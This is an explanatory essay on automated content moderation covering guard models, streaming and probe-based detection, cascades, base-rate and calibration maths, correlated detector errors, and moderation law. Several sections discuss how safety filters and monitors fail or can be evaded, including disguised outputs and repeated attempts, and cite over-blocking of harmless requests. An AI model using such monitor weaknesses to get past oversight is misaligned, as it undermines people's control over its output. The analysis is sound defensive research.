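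YuFeng-XGuard combines this with the design of a guard model. It has 28 built-in categories of harm, each with a short code, and the first token it writes is the code for the best match or for "safe". The probability of that token is the confidence score, and a site can set a different threshold for each category. The prompt lists the built-in categories by name only, since the model learned their definitions in training. In the larger of the two versions, an operator can also add a category or rewrite an existing one in plain language. The built-in category for abusive language covers insults that attack or degrade someone, so the post about the bus might pass without any changes. The forum could make that more likely by adding a line that exempts quotation.

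Such edits do not always work. In one of two tests that Lin and colleagues built, they added a new category for goods that a shopping site prohibits, and 99 percent of YuFeng-XGuard's flags were correct. In the other, they widened or narrowed existing categories, and only 65 percent of its flags were correct, as were 52 percent of gpt-oss-safeguard's. One plausible reason is that a new category does not conflict with what the model learned in training, while a narrower definition of terrorism has to override the learned one. The exemption for quoted slurs changes an existing category, so it is the harder kind of edit.

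OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and a few short borderline examples. It warns against words like "usually". Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the models can handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt makes the verdicts somewhat less accurate. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A site with a stable rule and many past decisions may therefore be better off with a trained classifier, but a site that has just changed its rule does not yet have the examples to train one.

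### What the written reasons are worth

Policy-reading detectors can explain their verdicts, which OpenAI and Alibaba both present as a major advantage. An explanation that cites a rule and quotes the offending words can save a moderator time, but it is less reliable as evidence of how the detector reached its verdict.

YuFeng-XGuard writes its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. In one example from the paper, Lin and colleagues gave the detector a rule against suggestive passages that use more than three adjectives to describe a body part such as the collarbone. They tested it on a sentence about a woman's "delicate, slender, porcelain-white fingers" tracing "the smooth, elegant curve of her collarbone". The detector flagged the sentence with a confidence of 0.90 and explained that it described the collarbone with four adjectives, but then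 listed five, three of which describe the fingers. The verdict may be defensible under a generous reading of the rule, but the stated reason is wrong, and a user who received it would have good grounds for an appeal.

gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning before its verdict, and the reasoning can affect the verdict but may still be unreliable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content and language that does not match the policy the model was given. OpenAI deliberately did not train the models to produce reasoning that looks good, because it wants developers to be able to learn from the reasoning how the models handle a policy. Such training might teach a model to write neater justifications without changing how it reaches its verdicts.

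Having a detector explain its reasons before giving a verdict does not necessarily improve the verdict. OpenAI claims in its user guide that asking gpt-oss-safeguard for a rationale makes it reason more carefully. Lin and colleagues tested both orders on versions of their own model. After ordinary training on examples, the model did slightly worse on all eight groups of tests when it explained itself first. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts removed most of that disadvantage and gave a clear gain on multilingual prompts. So the benefit depends on whether training has taught the model to use its own reasoning.

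A detector's explanations are most useful when someone can check them. A moderator who sees "breaks rule 4: contains a slur" next to a post that quotes a slur can tell that the detector missed the exception for quotation. A policy writer who sees the same mistake twenty times knows which sentence of the policy to rewrite.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, a few words at a time. If a detector needs the complete answer, the developer must either make the user wait for it or let the user read any harmful text before the check starts.

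One solution is to run an ordinary guard repeatedly on the unfinished answer, but each check starts again from the beginning. With a check every 32 tokens, an answer of 1,024 tokens needs 32 checks, which together process 16,896 tokens. The Qwen team built a second version of its guard, Stream Qwen3Guard, to avoid this repetition. It processes each new token once and keeps the results of its earlier work, so it processes only 1,024 tokens for the same answer. After every token, a small classifier on the guard's last layer computes the probabilities that the text is safe, controversial or unsafe. A separate classifier checks the user's prompt before the answer begins.

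To train such a guard, the team needed to know at which token an answer becomes harmful, but existing labels cover whole answers. The team therefore cut each harmful answer off after every token and had several language models continue it from there. If at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut was a candidate for the start of the harm. But an opening such as "Sure, here is how" may lead to harm almost every time without being harmful itself, so a large model also judged the text up to the cut, with instructions not to guess what might follow. The team marked the first token that met both conditions as the start of the harm.

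The guard raises an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row, so a single odd token doesn't stop an answer. In about 86 percent of 813 harmful or controversial answers, its first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had picked. It did less well on answers that included a model's rambling private reasoning, where it raised the alarm within 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time. Its overall accuracy was roughly two points lower than that of the version that waits for the full answer.

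Some of that loss is unavoidable, because later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. If a chatbot drafted the post about the bus, the slur would appear before the sentence that condemns it. A streaming detector would have to either stop the answer too early or let the slur through before processing the condemnation. A developer can reduce the problem by holding back the latest sentence or two until the detector has processed them, though this adds a short delay.

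Stream Qwen3Guard is a second model running alongside the chatbot. Another method needs less computation because it uses the chatbot's own activations, the vectors that each of its layers already computes for every token as it writes. The developer records activations from conversations labeled harmful or harmless and trains a small classifier on them, often called a probe. The simplest kind works like the last step of an encoder classifier. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid function. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, that takes about 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with billions for the chatbot itself, so the check adds almost no computation or delay.

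Probes have several limits. Only the company or person running a model can see its activations, so a social network cannot use this kind of probe on a reply that a user pasted in from a commercial chatbot. The developer must also retrain the probe after each model release, because the same position in the vector has a different meaning in the next model. Finally, a simple probe may detect the topic instead of the harm. Conversations that discourage suicide have much in common with conversations that encourage it, so the training data must include plenty of both for the probe to tell them apart.

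### Cascades

The designs differ enormously in the work they do for each message.

| Detector | Parameters (learned weights) | Training examples | Work per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (2022 model) | 102 million | 38 million | One pass through the network |
| Llama Guard | 7 billion | About 10,500 | One pass for a score, a few more tokens for the categories |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 to 8 billion | 1.19 million | A short label and category |
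| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2.8 million, plus policy examples for the larger version | One token for the verdict; explanation optional |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | About 20 or 120 billion | Undisclosed | Written reasoning, then the verdict |

Few sites could afford to run a reasoning model on every message. In a cascade, a cheap detector checks every message and passes some to a more expensive one, which can pass the hardest to a person. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per message and the expensive one costs 200. Checking a million messages with the expensive detector alone would cost 200 million units. If the cheap detector passes on 3 percent, the total is 1 million plus 30,000 × 200, or 7 million units. The other 97 percent also avoid the longer wait for the second check.

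Sites can choose which messages to check more closely in two ways, one of which is by topic. OpenAI does this in areas such as self-harm and biology. Small, fast classifiers with high recall flag any text that might concern the topic, and Safety Reasoner then decides which of those texts break the policy. The classifiers can raise many false alarms without doing much harm, because Safety Reasoner filters them out. When even this is too slow, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on, and steps in afterwards if it finds a violation.

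The alternative is to select by confidence. A site might leave up anything that scores below 0.2, remove anything above 0.9 and pass on the rest. The post about the bus, at 0.60, would go to the policy-reading detector, which could apply the exception for quotation. If the policy did not cover the case, the post would go to a moderator. OpenAI's user guide advises sites to state in the policy that ambiguous cases go to human review. Moderators are too slow to check a chatbot's answer while the user waits, so this step works much better for platform posts and reviews of suspicious accounts than for live conversations.

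A cascade can correct the false alarms of its first stage but not its misses. If the cheap detector forwards 95 of 100 harmful messages and the expensive one recognises 90 percent of those, the cascade catches about 86. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 95. The first stage is also likely to miss the messages that most need careful reading. For example, somebody planning an attack might write that the hostel on Mill Lane has wooden stairs and only one exit. Because the sentence contains no slur, threat or violent word, a cheap classifier would probably give it a very low score. The expensive detector, which might have identified it as harmful from the rest of the thread, would then never receive it.

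Selecting by confidence also requires a well-calibrated detector, meaning one that is right about 90 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping verdicts by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct, and averaging the gaps. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard they tested had an error of more than 30 points on at least one format that was new to it, such as an agent's log or an unfamiliar policy. A guard with a gap that size might be 95 percent confident but right only 65 percent of the time, and its confident mistakes would never reach the second stage. Pham and colleagues therefore trained their own guard with a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence, since an underconfident guard only sends more work to the reviewers.

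## Theory of detection errors at scale

Harmless messages are so common that a detector can correctly classify 99 percent of them and still be wrong about most of the messages it flags.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose people send 100 million messages a day on a platform, and 0.1 percent of them, or 100,000, are harmful. That base rate is plausible for a single kind of harm, since OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal thoughts in ChatGPT messages was about half as high. If the platform's detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, it catches 95,000 harmful messages and misses 5,000. It also flags 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless messages. Precision is therefore 95,000 ÷ 1,094,000, or about 8.7 percent, with more than ten false flags for every correct one. At 30 seconds per flag, moderators would need about 9,100 hours to review a day's flags, which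 would take more than 1,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Better recall would hardly help this platform. Even if the detector caught every harmful message, precision would rise only to 9.1 percent. The platform needs a lower false positive rate. For half the flags to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so

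f = b × r ÷ (1 − b) = 0.001 × 0.95 ÷ 0.999 = 0.00095

or about 0.095 percent. That is one false flag for every 1,050 or so harmless messages, a tenth of the rate the detector has now. For 90 percent precision, the rate would have to be nine times lower again.

| Base rate | Precision at 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 95% |
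| 10% | 91.3% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.0095% |

The top row shows why test scores can mislead. Researchers often build test sets in which about half the texts are harmful, because a random sample of real messages would contain hardly any. On such a set, this detector has a precision of 99 percent and an F1 score of 0.97, but on the platform its F1 score is 0.16.

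Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, so they are the better numbers to take from a test. But they apply to a platform only if the test texts resemble the platform's. Test builders often pick harmless examples that look harmful, such as questions about killing a mosquito, and a detector will probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary messages like "see you at six". The platform may also have kinds of harmful messages that the test left out.

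Very low false positive rates are hard to measure. A detector that flags none of 1,000 harmless texts could still have a true false positive rate as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.095 percent, a tester would need about 3,150 harmless texts with no false flags.

Current guards are far from that. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three of them on 13 public datasets. The average false positive rates were 6 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard, 7 percent for Qwen3Guard and 10 percent for IBM's Granite Guardian, and the guards missed between 46 and 59 percent of the texts they should have flagged. Many of the datasets contain attempts to hijack an AI system, which are quite different from hate speech or threats, so the miss rates in particular may not apply to ordinary moderation. Still, a 6 percent false positive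 rate would produce about 6 million false flags a day on the example platform.

### A threshold based on costs

Low precision does not by itself make a detector useless. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, F the cost of a false flag and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform flags the text, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it leaves the text alone, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

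(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a platform responds to a flag by showing the user a helpline number, and failing to show it to someone in danger is 99 times as bad as showing it to someone who is fine. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 100, or 1 percent. If the platform instead closes the account, and closing one wrongly is three times as bad as leaving an abusive one open, the threshold is 75 percent. Text with a 30 percent chance of being harmful should therefore trigger the helpline number but not the closure, and the platform can use one detector with two thresholds for both responses.

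By the same reasoning, the platform's million flags together do more good than harm if 95,000 × M is greater than 999,000 × F, that is, if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false flag. This is plausible if a flag triggers a helpline message, but much less so if it deletes a post. Even if the flags are worthwhile in total, the platform could usually do better by dropping those with the lowest probabilities of being correct.

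Nobody knows F, the harm from a false flag, or M, the harm from a miss. A false flag harms the user whose post is removed, while a miss may harm a person the post threatens, so comparing the two takes a moral judgement. Any platform that sets a threshold makes that judgement, even unintentionally, because every threshold implies a ratio of F to M. A threshold of 0.5, the default in much software, implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.9 implies that a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss.

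A more technical weakness is that the formula assigns the same cost to every false flag. When moderators have a backlog, each extra false flag also delays their response to real threats. A platform with a fixed number of moderators may do better to have them review messages in descending order of p × M until their time runs out. For messages with the same M, this only requires the detector to rank them correctly, whereas the cost formula requires p to be an accurate probability.

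### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90 percent

A change in the base rate alone can make a detector's accurate probabilities wrong. Suppose a detector is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that the text is harmful. On the example platform, harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the odds that a text with that score is harmful are 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9 percent. A text would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

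LLaDA-Guard, the detector that compares how probable a text is under each label, has the same problem. By default it flags any text with a score above 0, and *Safety Reconstructed* acknowledges that this assumes harmful and harmless texts are equally common. On the example platform, if missed harmful texts and false alarms were equally bad, the right threshold would be the natural logarithm of 999, or about 6.9. The paper adds that the real proportion is often unknown. Even if a platform knows the proportion, this correction is valid only if its texts are like those in training.

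In the usual measure of calibration error, each confidence band counts in proportion to the number of verdicts in it:

error = sum over bands of (share of verdicts in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. For 80 of them, its average confidence is 95 percent and 85 percent are right. For the other 20, its average confidence is 60 percent and 55 percent are right. Weighting the gap between confidence and accuracy by each group's share of the verdicts gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 percentage points.

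Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they were generally overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10 as poor. Error also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68 points on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

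High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. On prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 but a calibration error of 35 points. Some of the guards also seemed to judge mainly the user's question instead of the chatbot's answer. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a blank response, which can't be harmful, it gave "safe" an average probability of 63 percent after harmless prompts but only 16 percent after harmful ones.

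The researchers also tried two ways to correct the guards' scores without retraining. Temperature scaling adjusts T, the setting in ShieldGemma's formula, which changes the scores but not the verdicts. Contextual calibration runs the guard on a blank text, treats any preference for one label as bias, and corrects for it. It cut Llama Guard 3's error on prompts from 16.1 to 15.4 points but raised its error on responses from 24.0 to 30.6. Neither method brought any guard's average error below 11 points.

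Newer guards look better, at least on familiar kinds of text. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average error of 8.8 points for LLaDA-Guard and 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that outputs only a label. Its error was 4.3 points, or 1.5 after temperature scaling. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards can give quite different scores to paraphrases of the same text, and that training them to be consistent also improved their calibration.

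The smallest Qwen3Guard was one of the guards that Pham and colleagues found badly calibrated on new formats. Its calibration errors were about 40 to 49 points on those formats but only 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and responses. The low figures for ordinary text show how much such measurements depend on method. *Safety Reconstructed* used several of the same datasets but reported an error of 13.8 points, and the difference may come partly from the size of the guard or from how each team counted the label "controversial".

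The calibration error has a more basic flaw for rare harms. A program that gave every message on the example platform a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated but catch nothing. The usual bands are also too wide for low thresholds. A message with a 5 percent chance of being harmful and one with a 0.1 percent chance both count as "safe" verdicts with at least 95 percent confidence, so they normally fall in the same band. But with a threshold of 1 percent, only the first should trigger the helpline message.

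Written reasoning can make a safety classifier less useful at low false positive rates. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved its overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent it cut recall from 40.0 to 13.8 percent. The model's confidence tended to grow as it reasoned, even when it was wrong. In one case, the probability it gave to "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9 to 99 percent. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gave 99.8 percent of texts a score of practically 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold. Asking the model to state its confidence does not solve the problem, since Chegini and colleagues found that stated confidence usually worked less well than token probabilities.

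Poorly calibrated scores can still put cases in a useful order. Faulkner and colleagues trained separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was correct, and tested each on a dataset it had not seen. Even the best had a calibration error of about 21 points. But when the best model ranked gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, those in the top fifth were correct about 37 percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth. Moderators with time to check only a fifth of the verdicts should therefore check the bottom fifth, though they couldn't use the scores to estimate how many mistakes remained in the rest.

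### Combining detectors

If two detectors each miss 10 percent of harmful texts and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If they miss exactly the same texts, both will miss 10 percent and the second detector adds nothing. For two detectors with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

share that both miss = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses, 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones.

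Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different detectors miss the same cases, using 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. Both judges missed the same 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their misses were independent. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed more on its own, 13.4 percent. But only 1.3 percent of the actions got past both the patterns and one judge, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

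A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to a group of detectors. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which caught more actions but none that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the actions, yet for each group of judges it stopped two or three that the group had not. This count treats actions sent to a human reviewer as not stopped. The tests covered agents' actions rather than hateful posts, and nobody was trying to evade the checks. On an unfamiliar dataset, the main set of patterns missed about half the dangerous actions, and its misses overlapped more with the judges' misses.

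The effect on false flags depends on how a platform combines the verdicts. If it flags a message when either detector does, it misses fewer harmful messages but includes both detectors' false flags. If it requires both detectors to flag the message, as a cascade does, it removes many false flags but misses any harmful message that either detector misses. The table applies both rules to the 100 million messages, using two detectors that each have 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. The correlation of 0.43 is close to what Yang found between judges' misses, and the table assumes for illustration that false flags are equally correlated.

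| Rule | Correlation | Harmful messages caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | – | 95,000 | 999,000 | 8.7% |
| Either flags | 0 | 99,750 | 1,988,000 | 4.8% |
| Either flags | 0.43 | 97,700 | 1,563,000 | 5.9% |
| Both flag | 0 | 90,250 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Both flag | 0.43 | 92,300 | 435,000 | 17% |

Requiring two independent detectors to agree would almost solve the base-rate problem, but it would add about 5,000 misses. If the detectors are correlated, most of that benefit disappears, and five out of six flags are still wrong.

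Errors may overlap because some texts are hard for any detector, or because language models learn similar habits from similar data. Yang could not separate the two causes. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the overlap between judges, depending on the method.

The evidence that buying the second detector from a different company reduces shared errors is weak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. On one set of test questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found positively correlated errors in at least 89 percent of 498 combinations of model pair and dataset, and mixing model families barely reduced the shared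 error. Neither paper tested moderation, but guards are built from the same kinds of models. A different type of evidence, such as a user's report, is probably a better second layer.

### What no outside filter can guarantee

The calculations so far use average error rates. Two groups of theorists have concluded that a filter outside a language model could never stop everything harmful.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) begin *LLM Censorship* with programs, since language models write code. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, so a filter can't recognise every harmful program. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly cover real ones.

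Their second result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow any instruction about the form of its answer, and that a disguised text counts as harmful if the recipient can recover its meaning. A filter without information about what the recipient can recover can't rule out a hidden meaning in any text, so it would have to block everything to be certain of stopping all harm.

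*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses assumptions from cryptography, chiefly that certain puzzles take a long time to solve by any method. Under these assumptions, it proves that language models can exist for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones. A related result shows that a filter on the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. Both results concern filters without access to the model's internal workings, so they leave open whether probes on a model's activations would work.

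Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in security systems have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. They cite a theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016. This is a fair warning against promising that a filter will stop everything. But a proof that some model defeats every fast filter does not show that any particular chatbot does. It also does not show how often filters fail in ordinary use, and the detector on the example platform still stops 95,000 harmful messages a day.

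A low average error rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the detector, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64 percent of the time. But repeated attempts will also usually leave a record of blocked ones that an account review can find. Glukhov and colleagues similarly argue that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem, and limit the risk by controlling access and monitoring users instead of relying on a perfect filter.

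The impossibility results apply best when a user wants dangerous information and will work to recover it from a disguised answer. They matter less for threats and incitement. A threat has to be clear to the person it is meant to frighten, and a call to attack a refugee hostel has to be clear to the neighbours. The writer can use hints and slang that a detector doesn't recognise, but can't hide the meaning completely without losing the audience.

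## What trustworthy moderation requires

Users care about what a company does after its detector flags a post, as well as how often the detector is wrong. Suppose the post about the insult on the bus disappears from the neighbourhood forum. The post's author may want to know which rule it broke, whether a person looked at it and how to get it restored. If the company can't answer these questions, the author has little reason to trust its next decision, however low its average error rate.

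Several documents set out what companies owe people in that position. The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary moderation standards that human rights organisations issued in 2018 and revised in 2021. In July 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published two posts on automated moderation that draw on the Principles and make eight recommendations. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, asks for public comments on moderation by language models in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of the same demands legally binding.

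### Accuracy, consistency and equal treatment

The Santa Clara Principles, as EFF quotes them, allow automated removals and suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". They set no numerical threshold, and a single one would make little sense, since the acceptable error rate depends on what the platform does after a flag. EFF also quotes the researcher Rachel Griffin, who considers perfectly accurate moderation "intrinsically impossible". A company can still find out how often it is wrong, and Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools.

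To check such figures, a tester would take random samples of flagged and unflagged posts and have careful moderators label them without seeing the detector's results. Finding misses in the unflagged sample takes a lot of labeling because they are rare. On the example platform with 100 million messages a day, the 5,000 misses are about one in 20,000 unflagged messages. The tester should therefore sample more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to reflect how common those messages are. Counting only successful appeals would reveal some of the false flags but no misses.

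Users' complaints show which moderation errors they notice. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched seven Reddit forums about six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney, for words such as "censor", "ban" and "appeal". They kept 1,123 posts about moderation, most of them about making stories or pictures, and analysed a random sample of 130 with their 3,839 comments. Users generally found that the tools blocked pornography, scams and hate speech, but users of five of the tools also complained about blocks on harmless requests. One user's request for a portrait was blocked because it included the word "headshot". Users of all six tools thought the filters failed to consider context, for instance when they treated fighting in a medieval story as a violation. Searching for words like "censor" mostly finds people with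 a grievance, so the sample cannot show what share of requests the tools wrongly blocked. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, and the tools have changed a great deal since then.

Consistency means that the same content gets the same verdict. Without it, users cannot learn what a rule permits. One person reported on Reddit that Copilot's image generator had blocked "Batman and Catwoman getting married" but accepted "Nightwing and Starfire getting married". All four are DC Comics characters, so a rule about copyright should treat the two requests alike. To measure consistency, a tester can submit one text repeatedly from different accounts, then change details that the policy ignores, such as a name or a spelling, and count how often the verdict changes. Consistency alone is a weak requirement, because a filter that deletes every slur meets it even though it will delete the post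 about the bus every time.

EFF wants regular audits for bias, with particular attention to conflict zones, marginalised communities and languages with little training data. It cites a 2025 declaration in which free-expression experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned of over-removal, discrimination and the "erasure of linguistic and cultural diversity". One cause is poor training data. EFF also cites a Center for Democracy and Technology report that found that labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets were inaccurate and inconsistent, partly because few of the annotators spoke the languages.

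A test of equal treatment has to specify what should be equal. If a detector has the same recall and false positive rate in two languages, its precision will still be lower in the language where a smaller share of posts break the rule, meaning more of its flags there will be mistaken. A harmless post is equally likely to be flagged in either language, so the false positive rate is probably the better measure of fairness to users. Precision is more useful for deciding where flags most need a second look. Published figures are sometimes ambiguous between the two. EFF reports from leaked documents that Meta's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time, which could mean that 77 percent of deletions were wrong or that 77 percent of harmless posts were deleted.

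Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. This helps speakers of Maltese and Estonian but leaves out Arabic and Kiswahili, which are not official EU languages.

### Reasons, appeals and human review

Article 17 of the Act requires a company that stores users' material to explain its restrictions. The notice must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule that the material broke, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Users need to know what they did wrong to avoid repeating it or to contest the decision.

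Users of five of the six tools complained on Reddit about unclear explanations. Many got only a notice of a policy violation or a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request". Asking the chatbot for more detail often made matters worse. One user requested four pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of them. When the user asked why, ChatGPT replied that it did not know. Others received reasons that made no sense. A chatbot usually has no access to the workings of a separate filter, so any reason it offers is a guess.

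A good notice should let a reader who has not seen the verdict find the offending passage and name the rule it broke. A tester can then delete the passage and rerun the detector on the remaining text. If the detector still flags it, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

EFF wants users to be able to supply missing context when they appeal, and it wants human moderators to decide promptly. Iramina, Spencer-Smith and Yan also recommend requiring platforms to restore wrongly removed posts quickly. The Digital Services Act partly meets these aims. Platforms, except small ones, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision and may not settle complaints by automated means alone. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

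Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 American text and image tools in late 2024 and found that only five clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action. Most of those appeals covered restricted accounts, not blocked prompts or answers. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised people unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. One Reddit user reported waiting five months to recover an OpenAI account.

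The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of an appeal system, because a low share may mean either that first decisions are good or that reviewers approve whatever the detector did. A tester could tell which is true by appealing the removal of posts that independent moderators consider harmless and counting how many the company restores.

EFF's first recommendation is that automated tools should help human moderators, not replace them. One reason, according to the Oversight Board, is that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. But human review can be poor too. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, describes outsourced moderators who check hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each and a complex rulebook that keeps changing. The work can also damage their mental health, and EFF and the Board both count relief from it as a benefit of automation.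 The example platform would need more than 1,100 moderators to review every flag, which would be unworkable. A more realistic requirement is that a person decides appeals, account closures and cases that the policy leaves unclear.

Companies can test whether human reviewers add anything to automated moderation. One group reviews posts with deliberately wrong verdicts attached, and another reviews the same posts without verdicts. If the first group reaches those wrong verdicts much more often, its members are deferring to the automated system.

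Survey experiments give mixed evidence on whether people trust human moderators more than AI. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI Moderates Online Content*, asked 676 people to judge decisions about hate speech and suicidal thoughts. Participants trusted AI and human moderators equally overall, and trusted the AI more when they could give it feedback. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed American Facebook users decisions attributed at random to contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it. Both experiments predate moderation by current language models. A company could also raise trust without improving its decisions.

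### Audits, proportionate action and privacy

A company that tests its own moderation can choose tests that make it look good. Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar therefore argue that the law should require audits of automated moderation, and that these audits need independence, access, publicity and resources. EFF would extend audits to outside vendors, which matters for any site that buys its detector from one. The Digital Services Act requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers access to data.

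The Oversight Board's project shows how a company can meet some of these conditions but not others. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system based on language models. That should let it learn things no outsider could, but readers will have trouble checking its conclusions if the evidence stays confidential. A practical test of openness is whether someone outside the company can recompute its published error rate from a sample of its decisions.

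Moderation is proportionate when the response matches both the harm and the certainty of the verdict. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires services to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". By the calculation in the previous section, a 30 percent chance that a message is harmful may justify showing a helpline number but not closing an account. Gao and colleagues found little such grading in the policies they read. Apart from certain illegal material, the tools responded to blocked content in the same way whichever rule it broke. Even a mild penalty can have a large effect if it comes too often. One user of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got so many warnings for harmless prompts that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using it. An auditor could sample account closures and check what each user had done, the detector's level of confidence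 and whether a warning had come first.

Privacy limits how far a company should go to meet the other requirements. *Automation in Moderation* argues that laws encouraging automated screening create new sources of information for surveillance. The worry is greater for chatbots, because people tell them things they would never post. A detector can score a message without keeping it, but account reviews and appeals require records, and human reviewers have to read private conversations. Auditors also want samples of these conversations. Testing for privacy means finding out how long the company keeps unflagged conversations, which employees can open them, and whether it also uses safety records for other purposes, such as advertising.

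EFF advises lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation, either openly or in effect. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act already prevents EU governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or send.

### Which laws cover chatbots

Lawmakers wrote most of these duties with posts in mind. A chatbot user's rights depend on the country and on what the chatbot can do.

At least part of ChatGPT is now subject to the strictest level of the EU's Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce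 risks that include illegal content and harm to minors and to users' mental well-being.

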